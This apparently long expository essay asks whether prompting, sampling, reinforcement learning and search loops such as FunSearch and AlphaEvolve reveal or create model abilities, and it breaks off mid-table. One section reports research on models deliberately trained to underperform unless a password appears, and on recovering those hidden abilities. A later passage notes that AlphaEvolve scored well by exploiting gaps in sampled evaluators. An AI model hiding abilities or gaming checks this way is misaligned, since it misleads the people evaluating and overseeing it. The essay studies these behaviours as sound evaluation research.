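$$\frac{1}{p_1p_2p_3p_4p_5}\quad\text{with one final test,}\qquad \frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}+\frac{1}{p_3}+\frac{1}{p_4}+\frac{1}{p_5}\quad\text{with a test for each part.}$$

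With the same weights, a user who makes a million attempts has about a one in 10,000 chance of getting the program if there is only a final test, but is practically certain to get it if there is a test for each part. This is a much better argument for the creation view than universality is, because here the model writes the program. People who think these methods only reveal existing abilities can reply that the model could already write every part, though only rarely.

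The evaluator's contribution can be measured in bits. Picking one candidate out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the five stages take about 33. A single final test also supplies about 33 bits when a program passes, because log₂ 10¹⁰ is about 33. Testing in stages saves work because the information from each stage narrows the remaining search. On average, the verdict on one part provides about 0.08 bits, compared with about 3.5 billionths of a bit for the verdict on a whole program.

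In this example the model still contributes far more than the evaluator. If each part is 20 tokens long and has only one correct version, specifying that version takes about 312 bits. The evaluator supplies 6.6 of these bits, and the model's weights supply the other 306 or so. Someone choosing tokens at random with the same evaluator would need about 10⁹⁴ attempts for each part.

When the evaluator tests smaller parts of a program, it supplies more of the information and the model supplies less. If it could mark each token right or wrong, even the random typist would finish the 100-token program after about five million attempts. But the evaluator would need to have the finished program already, so it would supply all 1,560 bits.

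Solving a problem in parts takes far fewer tries only if each part can be tested separately. Suppose a combination lock has five dials with 100 positions each. A thief needs at most 500 tries if each dial clicks at the right position, but up to ten billion if the lock gives no sign until all five are right. Many hard problems are more like the lock that doesn't click. For example, Lean can confirm that a step in a proof is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof.

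Partial scores can also mislead. A timetable with three clashes looks close to a solution, but removing them may mean starting again. Occasional random errors in the tests do less damage. Suppose each test in the five-part example passes every correct part and 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the parts that pass will be wrong, and all five will be right only about once in 31 runs. If the finished program can be tested reliably, the search would still need only about 7,800 attempts at parts on average.

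One very hard part can remove most of the benefit of testing in stages. If the model gets four parts right once in 100 attempts and the fifth once in a billion, testing in stages still takes about a billion attempts. The parts may also depend on each other. If they all follow from one idea that the model produces once in 100 attempts, it will write the whole program correctly about once in 100 attempts, so testing only the finished program is enough.

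Someone also has to divide the task into parts, and the figure of 6.6 bits per stage does not include this contribution. Choosing the parts may be most of the difficult work, just as finding the key lemma may be when a prompt names it.

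## Experiments on hidden and rare abilities

When testers fail to get an ability out of a model, they usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or they chose the wrong prompts. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

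### Abilities hidden behind a password

For coding, they trained a Deepseek model with seven billion weights on two kinds of examples. If the prompt contained a password, the example answer came from a strong version of the same model. Otherwise, it came from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. The trained model wrote good programs when the prompt contained the password and poor ones when it didn't. They used the same method to hide other models' abilities to solve competition mathematics problems, answer multiple-choice questions and explain mistakes in code.

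A password contains nothing about programming, so adding it to a prompt can only reveal a programming ability the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that supply the ability themselves. For example, they would allow a prompt that asks a model to act as a professional translator, but not one that includes a French–English dictionary.

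The researchers mainly recovered the ability by fine-tuning, which changes the weights but can show what they already contained. On tasks with long answers, one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one program, so nearly all of the ability must have existed before fine-tuning. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each subject had a different password.

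Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden abilities without using good examples. They had the locked model write answers, graded them, and trained it on the better ones. This recovered most of the ability in coding and explaining mistakes, but worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely wrote a correct answer to reward.

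These experiments did not seriously test prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues had made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and considered the models poorly suited to testing them. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, compared prompting with fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind trained with a method called circuit-breaking. Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds on multiple-choice questions. For code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the tougher models.

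An ability can therefore be in the weights even if a competent team finds no prompt that elicits it. The password does elicit it, but if the password were ten random letters, someone trying every combination might need 140 trillion prompts. On the budget reading of "latent", the ability is within easy reach of someone who knows the password but not of someone who doesn't, although the weights are the same.

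Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover. A password-locked model can learn a simple rule for when to perform well, and its makers have just trained it to do the task well whenever the password appears. In a small experiment with made-up functions, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. Few natural cases are known. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

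### Counting successes over many attempts

An ability can also be hard to see because the model rarely succeeds. Researchers usually look for such abilities by measuring pass@k. Making exactly k attempts at a problem gives a noisy figure, so they make a larger number, N, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N would include a correct one:

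$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The model's score is the average of this figure over all the problems. If 5 of 10,000 attempts at a problem are correct, the problem's pass@1 is 0.05%, its pass@100 is about 5% and its pass@5,000 is about 97%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models that are now old up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs from software projects, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed more bugs than single attempts with GPT-4o, which cost $39.

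A single request can therefore badly understate what a set of weights allows, as people who hold the elicitation view would expect. But some of the gains look suspiciously large. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems on the first attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. Another possible reason is that a model can guess a short numerical answer but can hardly guess a working program.

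Guessing matters a lot on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which many of these studies use. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing will hit the right one within 1,024 attempts with probability

$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx 0.64.$$

On a 30-question exam, random guessing would get about 19 questions counted as solved. A model can do even better without solving any of them, because the question often rules out most of the thousand possible answers.

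Researchers can read a model's reasoning to see how often its correct answers come from guessing. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers by an eight-billion-weight Llama model to school arithmetic problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. They also found a problem whose official answer was wrong. The larger Llama model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller one gave it several times, so pass@k counted the problem as solved by the smaller model even though its answer was wrong.

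### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does change a model's weights, creates new abilities or only reveals existing ones. This kind of training is behind many recent gains in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training shifts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The model learns only from its own attempts, so it gets no reward on a problem that it never solves.

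In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models and a Llama model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models usually caught up and then overtook them. In one case, 450 steps of training raised the share of new mathematics problems a Qwen model solved in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the original model's abilities set an upper limit on the trained model's.

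Their figures support a weaker claim. They trained the same Qwen model with six versions of reinforcement learning. At 256 attempts, three of the six trained models slightly beat the original on the new problems, and all six did on an easier test. The differences were mostly around a percentage point, so a fairer conclusion is that the trained models' large advantage at one attempt had almost disappeared. They fell clearly behind the original only with longer training.

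On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. However, Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem for their main comparison on this exam, and with that many attempts, blind guessing would also be expected to solve about 19.

To guard against correct guesses, they removed the problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and found the same pattern in the remaining 18 of the 30. They then read the successful attempts at the hardest of these 18. They found valid reasoning from the original model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six.

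An example that Yue and colleagues present as a correct chain of reasoning shows how difficult such judgements are. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items, and the answer is 73. The original Qwen model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. A few lines later, it adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. It subtracts the second total from the first, so the two errors cancel and it arrives at 73. Only 195 residents own the rarest item, so someone who noticed this and guessed at random among the numbers up to 195 would also find the answer within 1,024 attempts more than 99% of the time.

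Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where the results are more convincing because a model can't realistically pass a set of tests by guessing. In one range of about 50 problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the original model also solved. The one problem that only the trained model solved is an exception to the claim that training adds nothing, but it could easily be luck.

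Training does seem to add abilities when the examples come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by distillation, that is, on worked solutions by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat the original by a wide margin at every number of attempts they tried. Distillation gives the model reasoning that it would probably not have found by itself.

Longer reinforcement learning may also change the result, a question Yue and colleagues left open. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, reports that models trained for much longer on more varied tasks beat the originals over a wide range of k, and solved some tasks that the originals failed no matter how many attempts they had.

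Wang and colleagues tested their argument about multi-step tasks on invented calculations that a model could not have memorised. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25 and sums start again at A after passing Z, so adding A, C, Z to B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models only on single calculations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60% on these. Training also made some models, especially in the Llama and Gemma families, worse at single calculations that they had previously done well.

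This is a large practical change, and by the thresholds that Wang and colleagues use, it is a new capability. But the model already had some ability at each step, and a scaffold might have achieved the same result. It could prompt the model for one calculation at a time, repeat each prompt 50 times and pass the most common answer to the next step. If the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered, the correct one will usually be the most common. It would be strange to say that training created the ability to do the chain but the scaffold only revealed it.

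### Sharpening a model without training it

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's better answers more common, a different way of drawing answers from the original model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea. They take the probability that the model gives to each complete answer, raise it to a power, and sample in proportion to the result:

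$$p_{\text{sharp}}(y)=\frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{z}p(z)^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha>1.$$

Suppose a model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With α = 4, these become about 61%, 19% and 19%. This is called sharpening because it shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. It helps only if the model's most likely answers tend to be correct.

Sharpening whole answers differs from the common practice of sharpening each token separately. Suppose the 40% answer starts with "First" and the other two start with "Let", so "Let" has a 60% probability of being the first word. Sharpening that token alone, by raising both probabilities to the fourth power, lowers "First" to about 16%. Sharpening whole answers raises "First" to 61%, because it leads to the single most likely answer.

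Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate the sum, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their software picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and compares the probabilities of the two versions. It always keeps the new version if it scores better by the rule, and sometimes even if it scores worse. The software repeats this many times as the answer grows. The method uses no training, examples or evaluator.

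Karan and Du report that this method nearly matched a common form of reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beat it on a programming test. It also did better than the trained models over many attempts, because its answers stayed more varied. Its many rewrites make it slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) gets similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where they applied Karan and Du's method to different models. On the 500 competition problems, the method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On recent AIME papers, which are harder, the method did no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token, partly because more of the long answers got stuck in repetition or stopped before reaching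 a final answer. The study tested only one configuration with one length limit, so a better sampler might close some of the gap. So far, the claim that sampling can replace reinforcement learning holds at best for some models and problems.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the original and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems to find what the training had changed. When the models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they sampled from the original. The choices differed at only about 4% of positions, but this mixture recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, similarly find that sharpening a model changes its output mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain.

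The trained model contributed more than the 4% figure suggests. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 tokens per answer, and each choice affected everything the original model wrote afterwards.

The trained model almost always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the original model to begin with this word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 19.3%, so a single word recovered about a third of the gain. This requires no change to the weights, although Zhang and colleagues knew which word to use because they had looked at the trained model's answers. They could not find a simple rule to replace the trained model's later token choices. Neither inserting words such as "Wait" at fixed points nor substituting the tokens the original model rated most likely reproduced the benefit.

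The mixture's answers were also more varied than the trained model's. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Some of the loss that Yue and colleagues found over many attempts may therefore come from a trained model repeating itself rather than from the better choices it has learned.

Whether a method changes the weights is therefore a poor guide to whether it creates an ability. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, yet in some experiments it does little more than make existing solutions common. There is a stronger case that a method creates something new when it brings in information from outside the model, as distillation and search engines do.

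### When the test accepts wrong answers

Pass@k doesn't measure how hard it is to find the correct answer among the attempts. When Brown and colleagues tested the smaller Llama model on the competition mathematics problems, it produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems within 100 attempts and for 98.4% within 10,000. They then tried choosing one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% of problems correct to 41.4%. Majority voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears only five times in 10,000 attempts.

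For code, the usual solution is to run tests and keep the first program that passes, but tests can miss mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show why extra attempts do not fix this. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct, and f the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. If the test accepts every correct program, then the chance that the first program to pass is correct is

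$$\frac{c}{c+f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Suppose the test wrongly accepts one in every 200 bad programs. A model that writes a correct program half of the time will almost always end up with a correct one, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will end up with a wrong one about five times out of six, even with unlimited attempts. A flawed test therefore does the most damage when a model's ability is rare, which is when repeated attempts were supposed to help most.

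Stroebl and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its original tests to select programs, then a much larger set of tests to check whether those programs worked. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

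They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for a correct program and subtracted up to eight for a wrong one that had passed. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. A model tends to solve the easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

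Rejecting a correct solution is usually a less serious error than accepting a wrong one. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected at least one solution known to be correct. A user can get round this by making more attempts, unless the tests reject every correct solution. Tests that give different results on different runs are worse, because repeated attempts give a wrong program more chances to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found such tests for 11.3% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite.

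The limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe comes from the evaluator, not the weights. With better tests, the same frozen model will deliver correct programs more often. Lean accepts practically no incorrect mathematical proofs, so nearly every proof that passes is correct, and a user with enough computing power can make use of a success that comes once in a million attempts.

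## Discoveries made by search loops: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A computer can check some mathematical constructions about as reliably as Lean checks a proof. For example, a short program can confirm that no three points in a list lie on a line and then count the points. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both depend on evaluators like this one. The count can also be used to tell which of two imperfect answers is better.

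### The cap set problem

Each point in the problem's grid has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3ⁿ points. Three different points lie on a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, so a line can leave the grid on one side and come back on the other. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line.

In two dimensions the grid has nine points. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and adding any of the other five would complete a line. The point (2,2), for example, lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1), because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 in both positions. The largest possible cap set in this grid has four points.

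The problem quickly becomes very hard as the dimension grows, and mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8 the grid has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. The largest cap set known before their work had 496 points, and mathematicians had built it by combining cap sets from lower dimensions in a complicated way.

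### How FunSearch works

The researchers first wrote most of the program themselves, leaving the model to write only the function that gives each point a priority. Their code sorts the points by priority and goes down the list, adding each point unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. This outline, which they call a skeleton, helps a great deal because any priority function that runs properly will produce a valid cap set, although a bad function will produce a small one.

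The first version of the function gives every point a priority of zero, and the program then goes through its list of points backwards. If the list is in ordinary counting order, the program collects 2ⁿ points, or 256 in dimension 8. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The system keeps several separate populations of programs. It picks one population and draws two priority functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
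2. It puts both functions into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the opening line of version 2.
3. Codey continues the text by writing version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the whole program with the new function in the dimensions of interest. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give an invalid answer. The others go into the population with their scores.
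5. From time to time, the system deletes the half of the populations whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with a copy of a top program from one of the survivors.

The prompt looks like a file where a programmer has been improving a function, so a plausible continuation is another improvement. Keeping the populations separate stops one early success from filling the whole pool with near copies of itself.

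Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model, Codey, as "frozen" and say they used it "without any fine-tuning on our problems". Codey had received extra training on computer code, but this happened before the search and was not specific to cap sets. The results took around a million samples from the model. A typical experiment ran 150 evaluators and 15 copies of the program that requests code from the model.

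FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a graded score and a program skeleton that isolates the difficult part. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that theorem proving is outside its scope because it is unclear how to score a partial proof usefully. Without such a score, the search has no feedback to guide it toward a complete one.

### What FunSearch found

The table compares FunSearch's cap sets with the best ones known before. The third column shows what the skeleton produces when every point has the same priority and the points are listed in counting order.

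| Dimension | Points in the grid | Equal priorities | Best known before | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 128 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 256 | 496 | 512 |

The largest known cap sets up to dimension 6 are the best possible, so FunSearch could not have beaten them. Without instructions for combining smaller cap sets, it matched the record in dimension 7 and beat the record in dimension 8 by 16 points, or about 3%.

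The winning function is only a few dozen lines long. Among other things, it checks whether a point has the same value at positions equally far from its two ends. The researchers used this clue to describe the set more simply, as four groups of 128 points. They noticed that some of the new set's properties are "strikingly similar" to those of the Hill cap, the already known 112-point cap set in dimension 6.

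The search involves a lot of chance. For some problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran several experiments and reported the best result, so a single run may well find less.

A second result concerns how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension increases. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, mathematicians define the capacity as

$$C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on C. The new 512-point set in dimension 8 gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is less than the 2.196 from the old 112-point set in dimension 6. The new set therefore did not improve the best lower bound, which was already 2.2180.

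To improve that bound, the researchers searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for building large cap sets out of smaller ones. FunSearch's first success raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They then limited the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and raised the bound to 2.2194 and finally 2.2202.

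Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, though it remains far from the best upper bound, 2.756. More than four-fifths of the improvement came after the researchers spotted the symmetry and changed the search, so it would be unfair to give the frozen model all the credit. But they found that pattern by reading the model's code, so it would also be unfair to credit them with it.

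FunSearch also produced practical rules for packing items into bins when each item must be placed as it arrives. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least space. FunSearch's rules tend to do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On one simulated set of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while a FunSearch rule used 0.03% more. On a standard set of much smaller problems, the figures were 5.81% and 5.30%.

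### What changed with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on a larger scale. FunSearch improves one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user marks which parts of the file the system may change. The model usually responds with a list of edits, each giving the old lines and their replacements.

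FunSearch shows the model only earlier programs, while AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include those programs' scores, the results of running them, written instructions and research papers. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can score a program on several measures at once, and it can run easy tests first to avoid wasting time on poor candidates.

Novikov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Their loop draws programs from a database, builds a prompt, gets edits from a model, applies them, runs the evaluator and stores the result in the database. None of these steps changes a model's weights, and earlier results reach the models only through later prompts.

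AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its models, compared with millions for FunSearch, but it does not necessarily use less computation, because each evaluation can take far longer. FunSearch requires each evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, so a million evaluations would take up to 333,000 processor-hours. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours on one candidate, and at that rate 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 compute-hours. Most problems need far less, but comparing only the number of samples leaves out a potentially large part of the computation.

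Much of that computing may go into a search that involves no language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "search mode" in which the model writes a program that looks for a construction, instead of one that builds it directly. The evaluator gives the program the best construction so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve it. A program from a single model response can therefore test millions of candidates, and the model may never write down the best construction itself.

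Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They point out that many of the matched constructions are probably the best possible.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

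AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. It works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The saving builds up when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of splitting would reduce the number of multiplications by about 12% compared with Strassen's method.

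A method of this kind computes 48 products, each multiplying a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Weighted sums of these products then give the answer. The weights amount to 2,304 coefficients, many of them zero. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started with a minimal code skeleton and designed many parts of an optimisation procedure over 15 rounds of editing. The language models contributed to this procedure, which then found the coefficients by ordinary numerical computation.

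Novikov and colleagues present the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years, but that claim is now doubtful. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. In his article, Kaporin describes a search by nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical technique.

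The two methods are probably different, however. Mathematicians count two methods as equivalent if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. By this standard, every method for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications is equivalent to Strassen's. According to later work cited by Dumas and colleagues, Kaporin's method for 4×4 matrices is not equivalent to AlphaEvolve's and requires complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's method does not require them, since Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates after which it uses only fractions and whole numbers.

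AlphaEvolve's method appears to be new, but it may not have been the first with 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, however, credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method for complex numbers, and lists 48 as the lowest known count for both complex numbers and fractions. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

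Other researchers have continued to work on the method. The University of Lille includes the version without complex numbers in its catalogue of matrix multiplication algorithms. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) present a version that needs a few more operations but whose rounding errors grow more slowly as the matrices get larger. They started from AlphaEvolve's result and found this version with their own mathematics and software.

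The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, describes how fast the necessary work must grow for very large matrices. Repeated use of the 48-multiplication method gives an upper bound on ω of about 2.79, but other techniques lower it to about 2.37. These techniques lead to a difficult optimisation problem, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve and modern optimisation methods on it. If its improvement holds up, it will be a significant result on a famous question, though it depends heavily on years of earlier work in which mathematicians turned the question into one that a search loop could work on.

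### Sixty-seven problems

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often a system succeeds, so *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, reports on all 67 problems they gave AlphaEvolve, including those they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems, improved on it in several cases, and fell short of it in others.

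The list included solved problems, where the best a system can do is match the known answer. AlphaEvolve also searches for examples, which usually settle only one side of a question. A cap set of 512 points proves that the largest cap set has at least 512, but it can't rule out one with 513. Preparing each problem usually took no more than a few hours, which made it practical to try so many.

Some apparent successes came from faults in the evaluator. A computer cannot check that a function is positive at each of infinitely many points, so an evaluator may check only a sample. AlphaEvolve could then get a good score with a function that drops below zero between the sampled points. Georgiev and colleagues encountered several loopholes of this kind and stress the need for careful evaluators.

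Results on the finite field Kakeya problem show how close a new construction can be to old ones. The problem uses a grid like the one for cap sets, but each coordinate takes one of p values, where p is prime. The aim is to find the smallest collection of points that contains a complete line in every direction.

In the nine-point grid, the smallest set that contains a complete line in every direction has seven points. The grid has four directions, with three parallel lines in each. Removing two points breaks at most two of the three lines in any direction, so at least one stays complete. But removing any three points breaks all three lines in some direction.

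In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It shows that the smallest collection has at most

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points. For p = 13 this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The best previous construction had the same first two terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the small remainder, which in the earlier bound could grow in proportion to p. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved that the construction works and derived the formula. Another system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into Lean code that a computer could check.

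The four-dimensional construction is even closer to a known one. After a simple change of variables, it is identical to a published construction outside a three-dimensional slice of the grid and fairly similar inside that slice. The slice contains p³ of the p⁴ points, so for p = 13 the two constructions agree on at least twelve-thirteenths of the grid. The new construction matches the two leading terms of the old bound and may be slightly better in the third.

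Georgiev and colleagues did not explicitly give AlphaEvolve the paper with the earlier construction. They regard the result as a great example of the system finding deep structure, and say that a person using more traditional methods might have needed a lot of time to find it. But the models could have encountered that paper or related work in training, though not the improvement itself.

People made a more important contribution to a related problem, on Nikodym sets. For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set must contain a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's first attempt was a useful starting point, but it used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. Working by hand, the mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces and added some randomness. The resulting construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's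 and the best previously known.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics". By this they mean results that needed the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had found because finding it would have taken too much time and effort. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a new and deep insight. They also think traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements.

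### Whether new answers require new abilities

The records were not in the training data, but in many of the cases where AlphaEvolve only equalled a published construction, the data may have included that construction or a very similar one.

The records are harder to interpret as evidence about ability. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that Codey mostly suggested programs slightly better than those in the prompt. If so, each step may have been well within Codey's ordinary abilities, although it would hardly ever have completed the whole chain on its own, as in the earlier example of the five-part program.

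The evaluator's scores added information that wasn't in the weights, but a rough calculation suggests they supplied only a small part of the finished code. Suppose AlphaEvolve kept the best of 1,000 suggested edits in each of its 15 rounds of editing for matrix multiplication. Choosing one edit from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the evaluator would have supplied about 150 bits in all. If each edit contained 100 tokens, specifying all 15 from scratch would take about 23,400 bits. On these assumptions, more than 99% of the information in the edits came from the models and their prompts.

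That figure may overstate the models' importance. Most of those bits go into writing code that runs, which any competent coding model can do. The few bits that made one edit better than another could matter far more to the mathematics. The calculation also leaves out the optimisation procedure's work in finding the coefficients.

Kaporin apparently reached the same number of multiplications with a conventional numerical search, which makes the models' contribution more uncertain. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts spending months specifying problems for AlphaEvolve, and their contribution is hard to separate from the system's. We can't tell from a record whether a weaker model, a simpler search or the same experts with ordinary software would have done just as well. To find out, researchers have to change one part of the loop at a time and run it again.

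## Tests of which part of a search loop produces the result

The simplest alternative to a search loop is independent sampling. The model generates many programs from the same prompt, without access to its earlier attempts, and an evaluator picks the best one. If this does as well as an evolutionary loop such as AlphaEvolve with the same model and budget, the loop's way of choosing and reusing programs can't be what produced the result.

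### Simple alternatives to evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal made this comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), using nine mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve had beaten the previous record. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, a prompt with few hints and a budget of $20 per problem.

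They also tested a slightly more elaborate method, sequential sampling. The model writes 20 programs, and the software picks three at random from those that ran successfully and adds them to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds, the process starts again. The prompt includes the three programs' scores, but high-scoring programs are no more likely to be picked.

The table shows three of the nine problems. The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping, which is 12 in three dimensions. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The circle packing problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Higher is better in every row.

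| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
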